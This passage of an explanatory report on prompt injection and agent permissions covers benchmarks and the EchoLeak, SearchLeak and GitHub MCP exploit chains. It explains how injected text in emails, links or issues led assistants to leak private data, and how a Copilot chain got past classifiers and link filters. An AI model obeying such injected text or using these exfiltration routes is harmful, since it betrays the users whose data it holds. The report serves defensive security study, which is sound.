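# Prompt injection and excessive agent permissions: disclosed exploit chains and the controls tested against them

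## How an injected instruction becomes a harmful action

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the software will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or an issue report in a software project, and never interacts with the system directly. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing output that embarrasses its vendor. An indirect injection usually harms the user, who has done nothing unusual.

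If a model can only produce text, a successful injection produces bad text, but much more can go wrong once the model can open files, send messages or move money. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection in such systems as an authorization problem, in which the harm depends on which actions the surrounding software lets the model take.

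### What happens in a tool call

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. The definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep information between turns and carry out multi-step plans. A bare language model takes one input and returns one output, so a filter on each side covers it, but no single pair of filters covers an agent.

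*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and a harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop between them. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the latest message from a hotel. The developer has already given the model a description of each tool and its arguments. The model responds with a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as the one that fetches a message, and fills in the arguments. This text has no effect by itself. The harness reads it, runs the tool with whatever credentials the harness holds, and appends the result (here the body of the email) to the context, the running transcript from which the model produces its next output. The model then proposes another call or writes its answer.

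Only the harness acts on the mailbox, so it is the natural place for a rule that stops a call before it takes effect. But the loop also puts the hotel's email into the same transcript as the user's request. Bouras and colleagues, who work on coding agents, trust the request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings, and distrust everything that comes from project files or running programs. Since the model reads both kinds of text, they treat every tool call it proposes as an untrusted request. Narisetty and colleagues make much the same distinction, but they credit Willison with the caveat that a user can paste in text a stranger wrote, which would then be wrongly labeled "trusted".

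### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Programs query databases in SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a surname from a web form, into a command. If the input contains SQL syntax, the database executes it as part of the command. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses the command before the surname is filled in, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder only as a value.

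A language model has no separate stage for telling instructions from data. The standing instructions, the request and the email all become tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two misleads experienced engineers because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. He thinks it quite possible that it never will. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, but ordinary language has no grammar that marks off commands in this way, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The same paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that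 neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give it less weight or screen it with a detector. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but they don't guarantee prevention. The design in *ASIDE* (2025) changes how the model represents text. It rotates the embeddings of data, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. However, this separation is still a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule like the one a parameterized query provides, and somebody still has to mark which text is data.

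### One email assistant, three sets of permissions

We now assume that a stranger wrote the hotel's email from the earlier example. Along with describing the rooms, it asks any software that reads it to look up the user's holiday dates and email them to the sender. We also assume that the model complies whenever its tools allow.

If the assistant has permission to read only this message, it cannot find the dates or mail them. The stranger can still make the summary omit the price or repeat a lie, and a misled user may then do something foolish, but the stranger can do little more harm than that.

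If the assistant can read the whole mailbox, it can find the dates in an airline's confirmation and copy them into the summary. The user then sees private information in an odd place, but the stranger learns nothing as long as the summary stays on the user's screen. However, the information can easily get out. Willison points out that loading an image from the web or clicking a link can send data out, so an assistant may be able to leak data even without a tool for sending it. If the summary goes to a shared team channel, everyone there can see any private information the model included.

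If the assistant also has permission to send mail, it can email the holiday dates to the stranger from the user's own address. The stranger could also have it forward any other message in the mailbox, or write to the user's contacts in the user's name. For the experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote attack scenarios with similar goals. The agent frequently followed injected instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user had a meeting with.

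The email and the model's mistake were the same each time, and only the permissions changed. David C turns this into a rule that designers should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. A designer can apply that rule using a list of the tools, without guessing what an attacker might write.

### Least privilege, authority and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computer security. One was least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They proposed it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. The principle suits agents because it limits damage even when the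 model makes an error, and nobody can promise that it won't. An assistant that summarizes one message would get permission to read only that message.

"Privilege" is ambiguous, however. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those that pass through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not. If Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it even though he never has permission. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "privilege", and considered the difference enormous.

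An agent's authority, meaning what it can cause to happen, can exceed its permissions. For example, an email assistant might be unable to send anything but save its summaries in a folder whose contents a second program mails to the whole department every evening. Permission to write a file then gives the assistant authority to mail the department, which a review of its own permissions would not reveal.

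Miller and Shapiro also explain how programs come to have so much authority. A standard Unix command for copying files receives two file names. It must be able to open any file the user might name, so even the minimum authority it needs includes all the user's rights over files. Another command receives two files that the system has already opened, and needs only those. Coding agents mostly resemble the first command. Bouras and colleagues describe this as ambient authority, meaning that the harness has the user's privileges, the model supplies names, and naming a resource is enough to act on it.

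An agent that carries out an injected instruction can be classed as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler the right to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's right. The billing information was lost.

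By Hardy's account, the code was correct until the staff gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. The compiler then had two sources of authority, its user's permissions and its own, and no way to specify which one applied to each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct the output there.

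An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email using its user's permissions is a confused deputy, like the compiler, but capabilities only partly solve the problem for agents. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact with a language model. Capabilities reduce what a confused agent can reach, but Bouras and colleagues, whose own design relies on them, acknowledge that an injection can still misuse any authority the agent holds for good reason.

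### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test only for data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant that can read and send messages meets all three conditions. Removing its ability to send should leave an attacker no way to get data out, and letting it read only a single message would leave very little to steal.

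The test is harder to apply than it looks. A mailbox is both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the address. Willison considers the ways to send data out almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can do it. He worries particularly about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and no maker can protect a user from the combination. Vendors usually fixed the cases that researchers reported to them by blocking the route through which data could leave. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) counts EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed, as another instance of the trifecta.

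An agent that reads untrusted text and can also delete files or transfer money can do serious damage without leaking any data. Breaking up the trifecta protects data from theft, but designers have to deal with actions like these separately.

### Three meanings of "overbroad"

People who write about agent incidents often call the permissions involved "overbroad", but the word covers three different faults, and fixing one may not fix another.

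An agent may have rights that its user lacks, as Hardy's compiler did. A company assistant that runs under an administrator's account and answers questions from all employees has the same flaw, and any employee can exploit it just by asking, without an injection. Running the agent with the rights of whoever is asking fixes this, but it does little against indirect injection, because the attacker is generally after the user's own rights.

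Permissions can also exceed what the task needs. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, a card game that needs a window, the player's input and perhaps a file for the saved game. On the common operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of the user's authority and could have searched their email. The remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions the task needs. Those are clear from a request like "Summarize this message", but hard to know in advance when the request is as broad as "Deal with my inbox".

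Finally, an agent's permissions may be too broad to be safe once it has read untrusted text. For example, a user may ask the assistant to read today's mail and answer the routine messages. The job requires both reading and sending, the user is entitled to do both, and a reviewer applying least privilege would approve both permissions. The attack in the stranger's email still works. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Narisetty and colleagues find the same idea in Biba's integrity model, a classical scheme where a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and may no longer alter anything above it.

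Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from replying to an email it has just read, because the stranger who sent it has no right to send mail from the user's account. Much of the design work on agents is aimed at keeping the protection without losing abilities like this one. In the dual-LLM pattern, for example, one model plans without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools.

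### Measuring attacks and defenses

Researchers mostly judge a defense by two figures. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The attack success rate means little without utility, because an agent that refused every request would score zero on attacks but complete none of the user's tasks.

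In *CT0* (2026), guards that reduced successful attacks differed in how many user tasks the agent could still complete. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard cut the successful attacks to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A fixed text filter stopped every attack, but the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 user tasks it attempted under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

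Those runs used AgentDojo, a benchmark that many papers on agent defenses share. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments, an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and filled them with invented data and 74 tools. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. For each environment they also wrote injection tasks, which are goals for the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment yields the attack cases:

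| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the attacker's text sits somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent will read during the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money moved and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report benign utility (tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack, and the targeted attack success rate, which is the share of cases run in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

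In the 2024 tests, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's incompetence, which is another reason to look at utility alongside it.

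Papers that report AgentDojo results do not always use the same set of cases. *SecOPD* (2026) uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases. All of the added cases are in Workspace, where 560 cases for 40 user tasks imply 14 injection tasks instead of six. The *AgentDojo* page in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, mentions an extension by the US institute during a joint exercise with its British counterpart. Some cases are also flawed because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, the attacker's text overwrites information that the user's task depends on, such as the contents of the bill to pay. No agent can complete that task, however well it resists the injection, so measured utility under attack is too low.

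The attacks themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense under test, while an adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that only testing with adaptive attackers reveals much about robustness. They would also give the attacker considerable resources, since security engineers conventionally assume an opponent who knows the design. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. A fixed list of attacks cannot show that. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but its ready-made attacks are static, and the AgentDojo evaluation in *SecOPD* uses one of them.

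CAISI compared existing attacks with ones tailored to a single model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the Workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, because a model's output varies from run to run. On a set of five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Those averages don't reflect how widely the tasks differed in harm, from an innocuous email to the execution of a downloaded program.

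About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported results for newer models. In a public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models were much less likely to work on robust ones.

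## EchoLeak: an assistant that could read everything its user could read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee can ask what a client agreed to last month, and Copilot will answer by searching the emails, files and chats that the employee has permission to open. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. An attacker could use it to steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open.

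### From report to repair

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, recounts the flaw's history largely through Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder. Gruss's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited for the patch before publishing on June 11. Gruss thought Microsoft had taken very long. He attributed this partly to the flaw being new, which meant the company had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

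INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The database rated the loss of confidentiality as high but listed no risk of an attacker altering data or interrupting the service.

According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. It also told Fortune that the flaw had not affected customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that a victim would have seen something like a broken link or image. Victims would therefore have had little to report, so Microsoft's assurances rest on what it could see in its own systems.

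### The chain

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searches for material relevant to a question and adds the results to the model's context along with the question. The search covers the user's mailbox, personal and shared files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search includes that email. Itay Ravia (2025), who wrote the original disclosure for Aim Labs, Aim's research team, places no restriction on who the sender could be.

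The attack began when the user asked Copilot a question and its search returned the stranger's email. The model then followed the instructions in the email. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the user did not have to open the email or click anything, although they did have to ask a question that brought it up. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but the accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral say the email enters the context through a search triggered by the user's question.

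The attack could then reach anything else in Copilot's context. Ravia lists the conversation so far, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. This is less than everything the user could read, but in an executive's case it could still be very sensitive.

The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, so a review of its permissions would have found no obvious way for it to contact an outsider. But the browser that displays Copilot's answers loads images automatically, so an answer could make the browser send a request with private data in the address. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Copilot had the authority to send data outside the company without having permission to, because the browser acted on its output.

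Microsoft had anticipated much of this, so Aim's researchers had to get past several protections in turn. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. A filter removed from Copilot's answers any links and images that pointed outside the company. A content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load things from, limited where image requests could go. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have led a suspicious user to the email, but the researchers found that they could suppress the citations.

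Of these protections, only the classifier was meant to stop the injection. The link filter and the security policy were meant to stop data from leaving, and naming the source would have helped only after the attack. None of them kept a stranger's email out of the same context as confidential documents. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behavior would have prevented the attack.

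Ravia and Willison describe the attack's novelty differently, but their accounts are compatible. Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first known zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, while Willison sees it as an extended variant of a data theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Ravia bases that claim on EchoLeak removing two limits of earlier demonstrations, in which either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could extract only very restricted data.

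### Was Copilot's access excessive?

Copilot never exceeded its user's rights. According to Microsoft's documentation, every prompt runs in the security context of the user who enters it, so an answer can include only items that user already has permission to open. This rules out the fault in Hardy's compiler, since an employee could not use Copilot to read a colleague's mail.

The stranger had no such rights, but Copilot carried out the stranger's instructions. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected resources through a more privileged Unix program, one that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. This is another case of the confused deputy, except that the deputy's rights came from its user.

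It is harder to decide whether Copilot could read more than its task required. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers. Copilot can read the employee's salary negotiations and every contract in the department's shared folder, which is far more than the one page of the staff handbook needed for the answer. But nobody knows before the search which document holds the answer, so the search can't be limited to that document in advance. Like Miller and Shapiro's file-copying command, Copilot needs access to anything the user might ask for.

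Microsoft's guidance on indirect prompt injection advises developers to apply least privilege to agents and remove each privilege after use. With a search tool, this advice is easier to apply to the results than to the search. The search could cover everything but return only a few passages to the model, and the harness could discard them after the model answers. That would reduce what an injection could reach, but it would make follow-up questions harder to answer.

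One defense of broad access is that the product is meant to search across a company's material. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* makes the more general point that organizations often have to connect AI systems to their own documents to get much benefit from them, and that doing so opens a path for indirect attacks when some of the documents are untrustworthy. Archer, whom the article quotes, calls this "a fundamental trade-off". The defense is convincing for read access, but it does not explain why an answer about parental leave should be able to trigger a request to a stranger's server, or why a stranger's email should be able to influence the answer.

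### "Scope violation"

Ravia calls the second problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In Ravia's view, this breaks the principle of least privilege, because an email from outside the organization should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. On this view, the excessive permission is in effect the email's, and Copilot's permission to search does not need to change.

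Ravia defends the new term with an example from older software. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Separately naming one kind, the stack overflow, helped them develop a check that blocks most attacks of that kind. Ravia hopes the new term will likewise lead to protections that work while an AI application is running.

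Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a term, since models have never been able to treat tokens differently according to their source. Gruss gives much the same diagnosis in Goldman's article, blaming EchoLeak on agents that use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The two sides agree on the mechanism, but the term also identifies where to put a control, at the point where outside text and inside data meet.

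As a rule for software, though, the definition doesn't distinguish attacks from some legitimate requests. Suppose a supplier emails a question about prices and the employee asks Copilot to draft a reply from the internal price list. The supplier's email should lead the model to internal data here because the employee has consented, but the software can only infer that consent from a short request. An enforceable rule therefore has to be cruder than the definition. For example, it might keep outside email away from internal documents unless the user has asked for that particular email.

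### What Microsoft changed and what the case study recommends

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also promised further layers of defense in a statement to Fortune, but gave no details. Reddy and Gujral, who worked entirely from public information, mention changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and report that the patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

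Microsoft (2025) set out its broader approach that July in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The company assumes that some injections may succeed and tries to design its systems so that they do no harm. It prefers deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, to probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only make success less likely. Its main example is control of outgoing requests. After Johann Rehberger reported that injected text could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route outright, along with some others, including certain untrusted links. Where it cannot block the harm, it asks the user for approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

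Blocking outgoing requests is an attractive fix for a search assistant because users lose almost nothing they want. Copilot can still search everything and answer in full. But a deterministic rule guarantees protection only in the cases it covers, and EchoLeak got past two such rules, the link filter and the content security policy. Blocking requests also doesn't stop the injection itself, so a stranger's email could still distort an answer.

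Reddy and Gujral would add controls earlier in the chain. They mainly propose restricting what Copilot retrieves according to its source. Copilot would answer from internal material by default, use outside material only when the user explicitly asks, and avoid combining the two in one answer. They concede that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. They also recommend marking outside text in the prompt and having a separate program check each answer for secrets and unapproved addresses before the user sees it. To stop data from leaving, they want the browser to refuse every destination except the few the application needs, and the user to confirm any attempt to contact an outside site.

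These recommendations come from analysis alone, without a reproduction of the attack or any experiments. The paper calls its table of which defense should stop which step theoretical, although one sentence about the table refers to "our tests". The table also contradicts the text on the main proposal, which is that Copilot should never use email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The text says EchoLeak "fails by design" under this restriction, but the table marks the restriction as failing to stop a zero-click leak. The text seems right about EchoLeak as Aim disclosed it, because without the email there are no instructions for Copilot to follow. The table's entry would make sense for an attacker whose words got into an internal document, perhaps because an employee had pasted them there.

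Microsoft has since built something close to this restriction. Its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces a setting that stops Copilot from citing, summarizing or drawing on email from outside the organization. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), a blog post for administrators, names EchoLeak as an example of the attacks the setting addresses. The setting reached public preview in June 2026 and is off unless an administrator turns it on. A Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) from May scheduled general release for July 2026, but in November the company postponed it to June 2027.

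Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes another new defense, a filter that quarantines messages before they reach the mailbox if it detects an injection. The filter has been in preview since July, and customers with the more expensive license for Microsoft's mail protection get it by default. It can miss attacks, and Microsoft says reliable detection of injections is still an open research problem. The setting that excludes outside mail doesn't depend on detection, and it also covers messages that arrived before an administrator turned it on. Unlike the filter, though, it makes the assistant less useful, because many of the emails that people want summarized come from customers and suppliers.

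### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another exploit chain in Copilot, this time in Enterprise Search, the version of Copilot for finding company data. Microsoft's entry, CVE-2026-42824, appeared on June 4, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) followed on June 15. As in EchoLeak, Copilot treated a stranger's text as instructions while it could read everything its user could, and the browser sent the data out in an automatic request. The protections that failed included one meant to make Copilot's output harmless and, again, the content security policy.

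The attacker's text arrived differently, however, as part of a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as the victim's request. The attacker could send the link through any messaging service, and because it led to a genuine Microsoft address, Varonis says ordinary phishing protection would not have blocked it. Varonis had earlier found the same method in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it still worked in a product with additional safeguards for companies.

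| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | An email from outside the company | Text in a link to Microsoft's website |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | Click the link |
| Permission held | Reading whatever the user could read | Reading whatever the user could read |
| Data within reach | Material already in Copilot's context | Whatever the attacker's text told Copilot to search for |
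| Way out | An automatic request by the browser | An automatic request by the browser |
| Repair | By Microsoft, on its servers | By Microsoft, on its servers |

SearchLeak required a click from the victim, which makes it look less serious than EchoLeak, and the scores partly reflect this. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) scores it 6.5 and notes that an attack requires user action, but still rates it critical on the company's own scale. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), and gave EchoLeak the same score. There is a case for treating the two alike, because an EchoLeak attacker had to wait for a question that happened to retrieve the email, and could then take only what was in the context. A SearchLeak attacker chose what to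 search for, and the search began as soon as the victim clicked. Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, which can be enough to take over an account if it contains a security code. It also lists meeting details, salary data and acquisition plans as at risk. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of the flaw and said it had fully mitigated it.

SearchLeak also shows a limit of using a text's source to decide whether to trust it. A rule that keeps outside email away from Copilot would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot never had to read an email. The attacker's text arrived as the user's own request, so a system that treats user input as trusted would have labeled it trustworthy. Willison had warned of the same mistake with text that users paste in.

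A stricter control on outgoing requests would have stopped both chains. Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Its advice to security teams focuses on reviewing every destination the browser is allowed to contact and making sure the application cleans Copilot's output before displaying it. Microsoft had said in July 2025 that it looks for variants of each reported problem. SearchLeak used a different part of the product and a different route from EchoLeak, so it does not prove that the EchoLeak repair failed. But a year after that repair, a browser could still send a company's data out through a destination that Microsoft had approved.

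## The GitHub connector: one access token for public and private code

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository and report a problem there by opening an issue. Only people the owner has given access can see a private repository. A programmer suggests a change to the code by opening a pull request, which the owner can accept or reject. Anyone can read the pull requests in a public repository.

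EchoLeak's attacker had to rely on the victim's browser to get data out, because Copilot could not send anything itself. Coding agents often can, because they are used to publish changes. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent connected to a GitHub account could copy private information into a public pull request after reading a single issue written by a stranger.

### MCP and the access token

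The agent reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under this standard, the maker of a service writes a program called an MCP server, which offers the service's functions as tools to any application that supports MCP. GitHub's official server has tools for reading files, managing issues and opening pull requests. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that MCP lets the model itself find and call tools according to the context.

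An MCP server also handles sign-in. Defra, the UK's environment department, explained in since-retired guidance that a similar Microsoft server uses the user's stored credentials to reach the online service. So the server supplies the credentials for whatever requests the model chooses to make.

With GitHub, the credential is often an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. GitHub checks what the token allows, but it cannot check who originated the request. The user sets the token's limits when creating it. GitHub's older tokens have a setting called "repo" that covers every repository the user can reach, public or private. Newer tokens can be limited to selected repositories and selected rights, such as reading code without changing it. Hardy's capability named one resource, but a broad token lets whoever writes the request, here the model, choose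 the repository.

### What Invariant demonstrated

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories for personal projects. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. They then planted an issue in the public repository, as any outsider could have done. Acting as the user, they asked the agent to look at the open issues.

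The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories, then opened a pull request in the public one that revealed details including the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The data belonged to the demonstration account, and Invariant did not report an attack on a real user. It published a record of one successful run, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

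By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does, although it gives no figures. Even a user who reads every request might approve this one, because an agent reading its user's files is not obviously wrong.

### A flaw in the combination

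Invariant's post first announces a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but later says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by patching it. The later description is better, because the server was supposed to be able to fetch an issue, read the repositories that the token covered and open a pull request, and the harm came from doing these in that order at a stranger's request.

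Invariant calls this a "toxic agent flow", in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. It contrasts this with tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool. TechRepublic reports an example from Microsoft in which an outside supplier's tool keeps its name and summary, but its description changes so that a finance agent hands over data on unpaid invoices. A close inspection of that tool could find the change, but inspecting GitHub's tools one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the agent was a confused deputy, using sound tools on an attacker's behalf.

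In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on Invariant's post, Willison points out that GitHub's server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so a user can be at risk with that server alone. He did not know the best fix and could only advise people to be very careful.

Still, GitHub is well placed to help. It has information on which repositories are private and whether an issue's author belongs to the project, and the harness needs both facts to enforce a sensible rule.

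### Did the user just configure the token badly?

An experienced administrator might object that the setup Invariant demonstrated was careless and violated least privilege, because the user asked about issues in one public repository but gave the agent access to everything.

The objection is correct for this demonstration. With a token limited to the Pac-Man repository, the agent would still have followed the stranger's instructions, but it could not have read the private repositories, so it could not have published the salary. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, because GitHub would refuse the request.

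A narrow token doesn't prevent all harm. The agent could still open a misleading pull request in the one repository it can change. The token also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools, so the agent could leak private data from a mailbox the user has connected.

The objection is weaker for tasks that need both kinds of repository. Suppose a company publishes a free code library and uses it in a private product. A customer reports a bug in the library, and a developer asks an agent to check whether the product is affected and propose a repair. The agent has to read an outsider's issue, read private code and write to a public repository. Invariant's attack used these same permissions, and the agent would keep them all under least privilege, as did the assistant that answers routine mail. A token can limit which repositories the agent can access and what it can do there, but it cannot make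 permission to publish depend on what the agent has already read.

Blaming the user also ignores why people create broad tokens. They usually set up a connector once, before they know what they will use it for, and a narrow token stops working when they move to another project. GitHub advertises its server as working across "any repository you have access to". Setup notes from Portkey, which makes software for managing connections to AI services, list "repo" among the permissions to grant. Invariant itself complains that token permissions are often too rigid and limit what an agent can do. Ending up with a broad token after following the instructions is hardly unusual, so better defaults would probably help more than better advice.

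### One repository per session

Invariant proposed a rule that works with a broad token. A program between the agent and the MCP server checks each call that involves a repository, and blocks it if the agent has already opened a different repository in that session. In the demonstration, the agent opened the public repository first, so the rule would have blocked the attempt to read the private ones.

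This rule is more convenient than replacing the token for every project, and it doesn't require anybody to recognize an injection. It would also block the developer's library repair and even a comparison of two public repositories. Invariant says the agent keeps its full abilities within the permitted repository, but gives no figures on how many ordinary tasks need more than one. The rule runs on Invariant's own product, Guardrails, so an independent test would be useful.

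The rule is crude because it treats every move between repositories as equally dangerous. The leak required a move from a private repository to a public one after the agent had read a stranger's text. Allowing the harmless moves would require information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and who may see it.

### What GitHub changed

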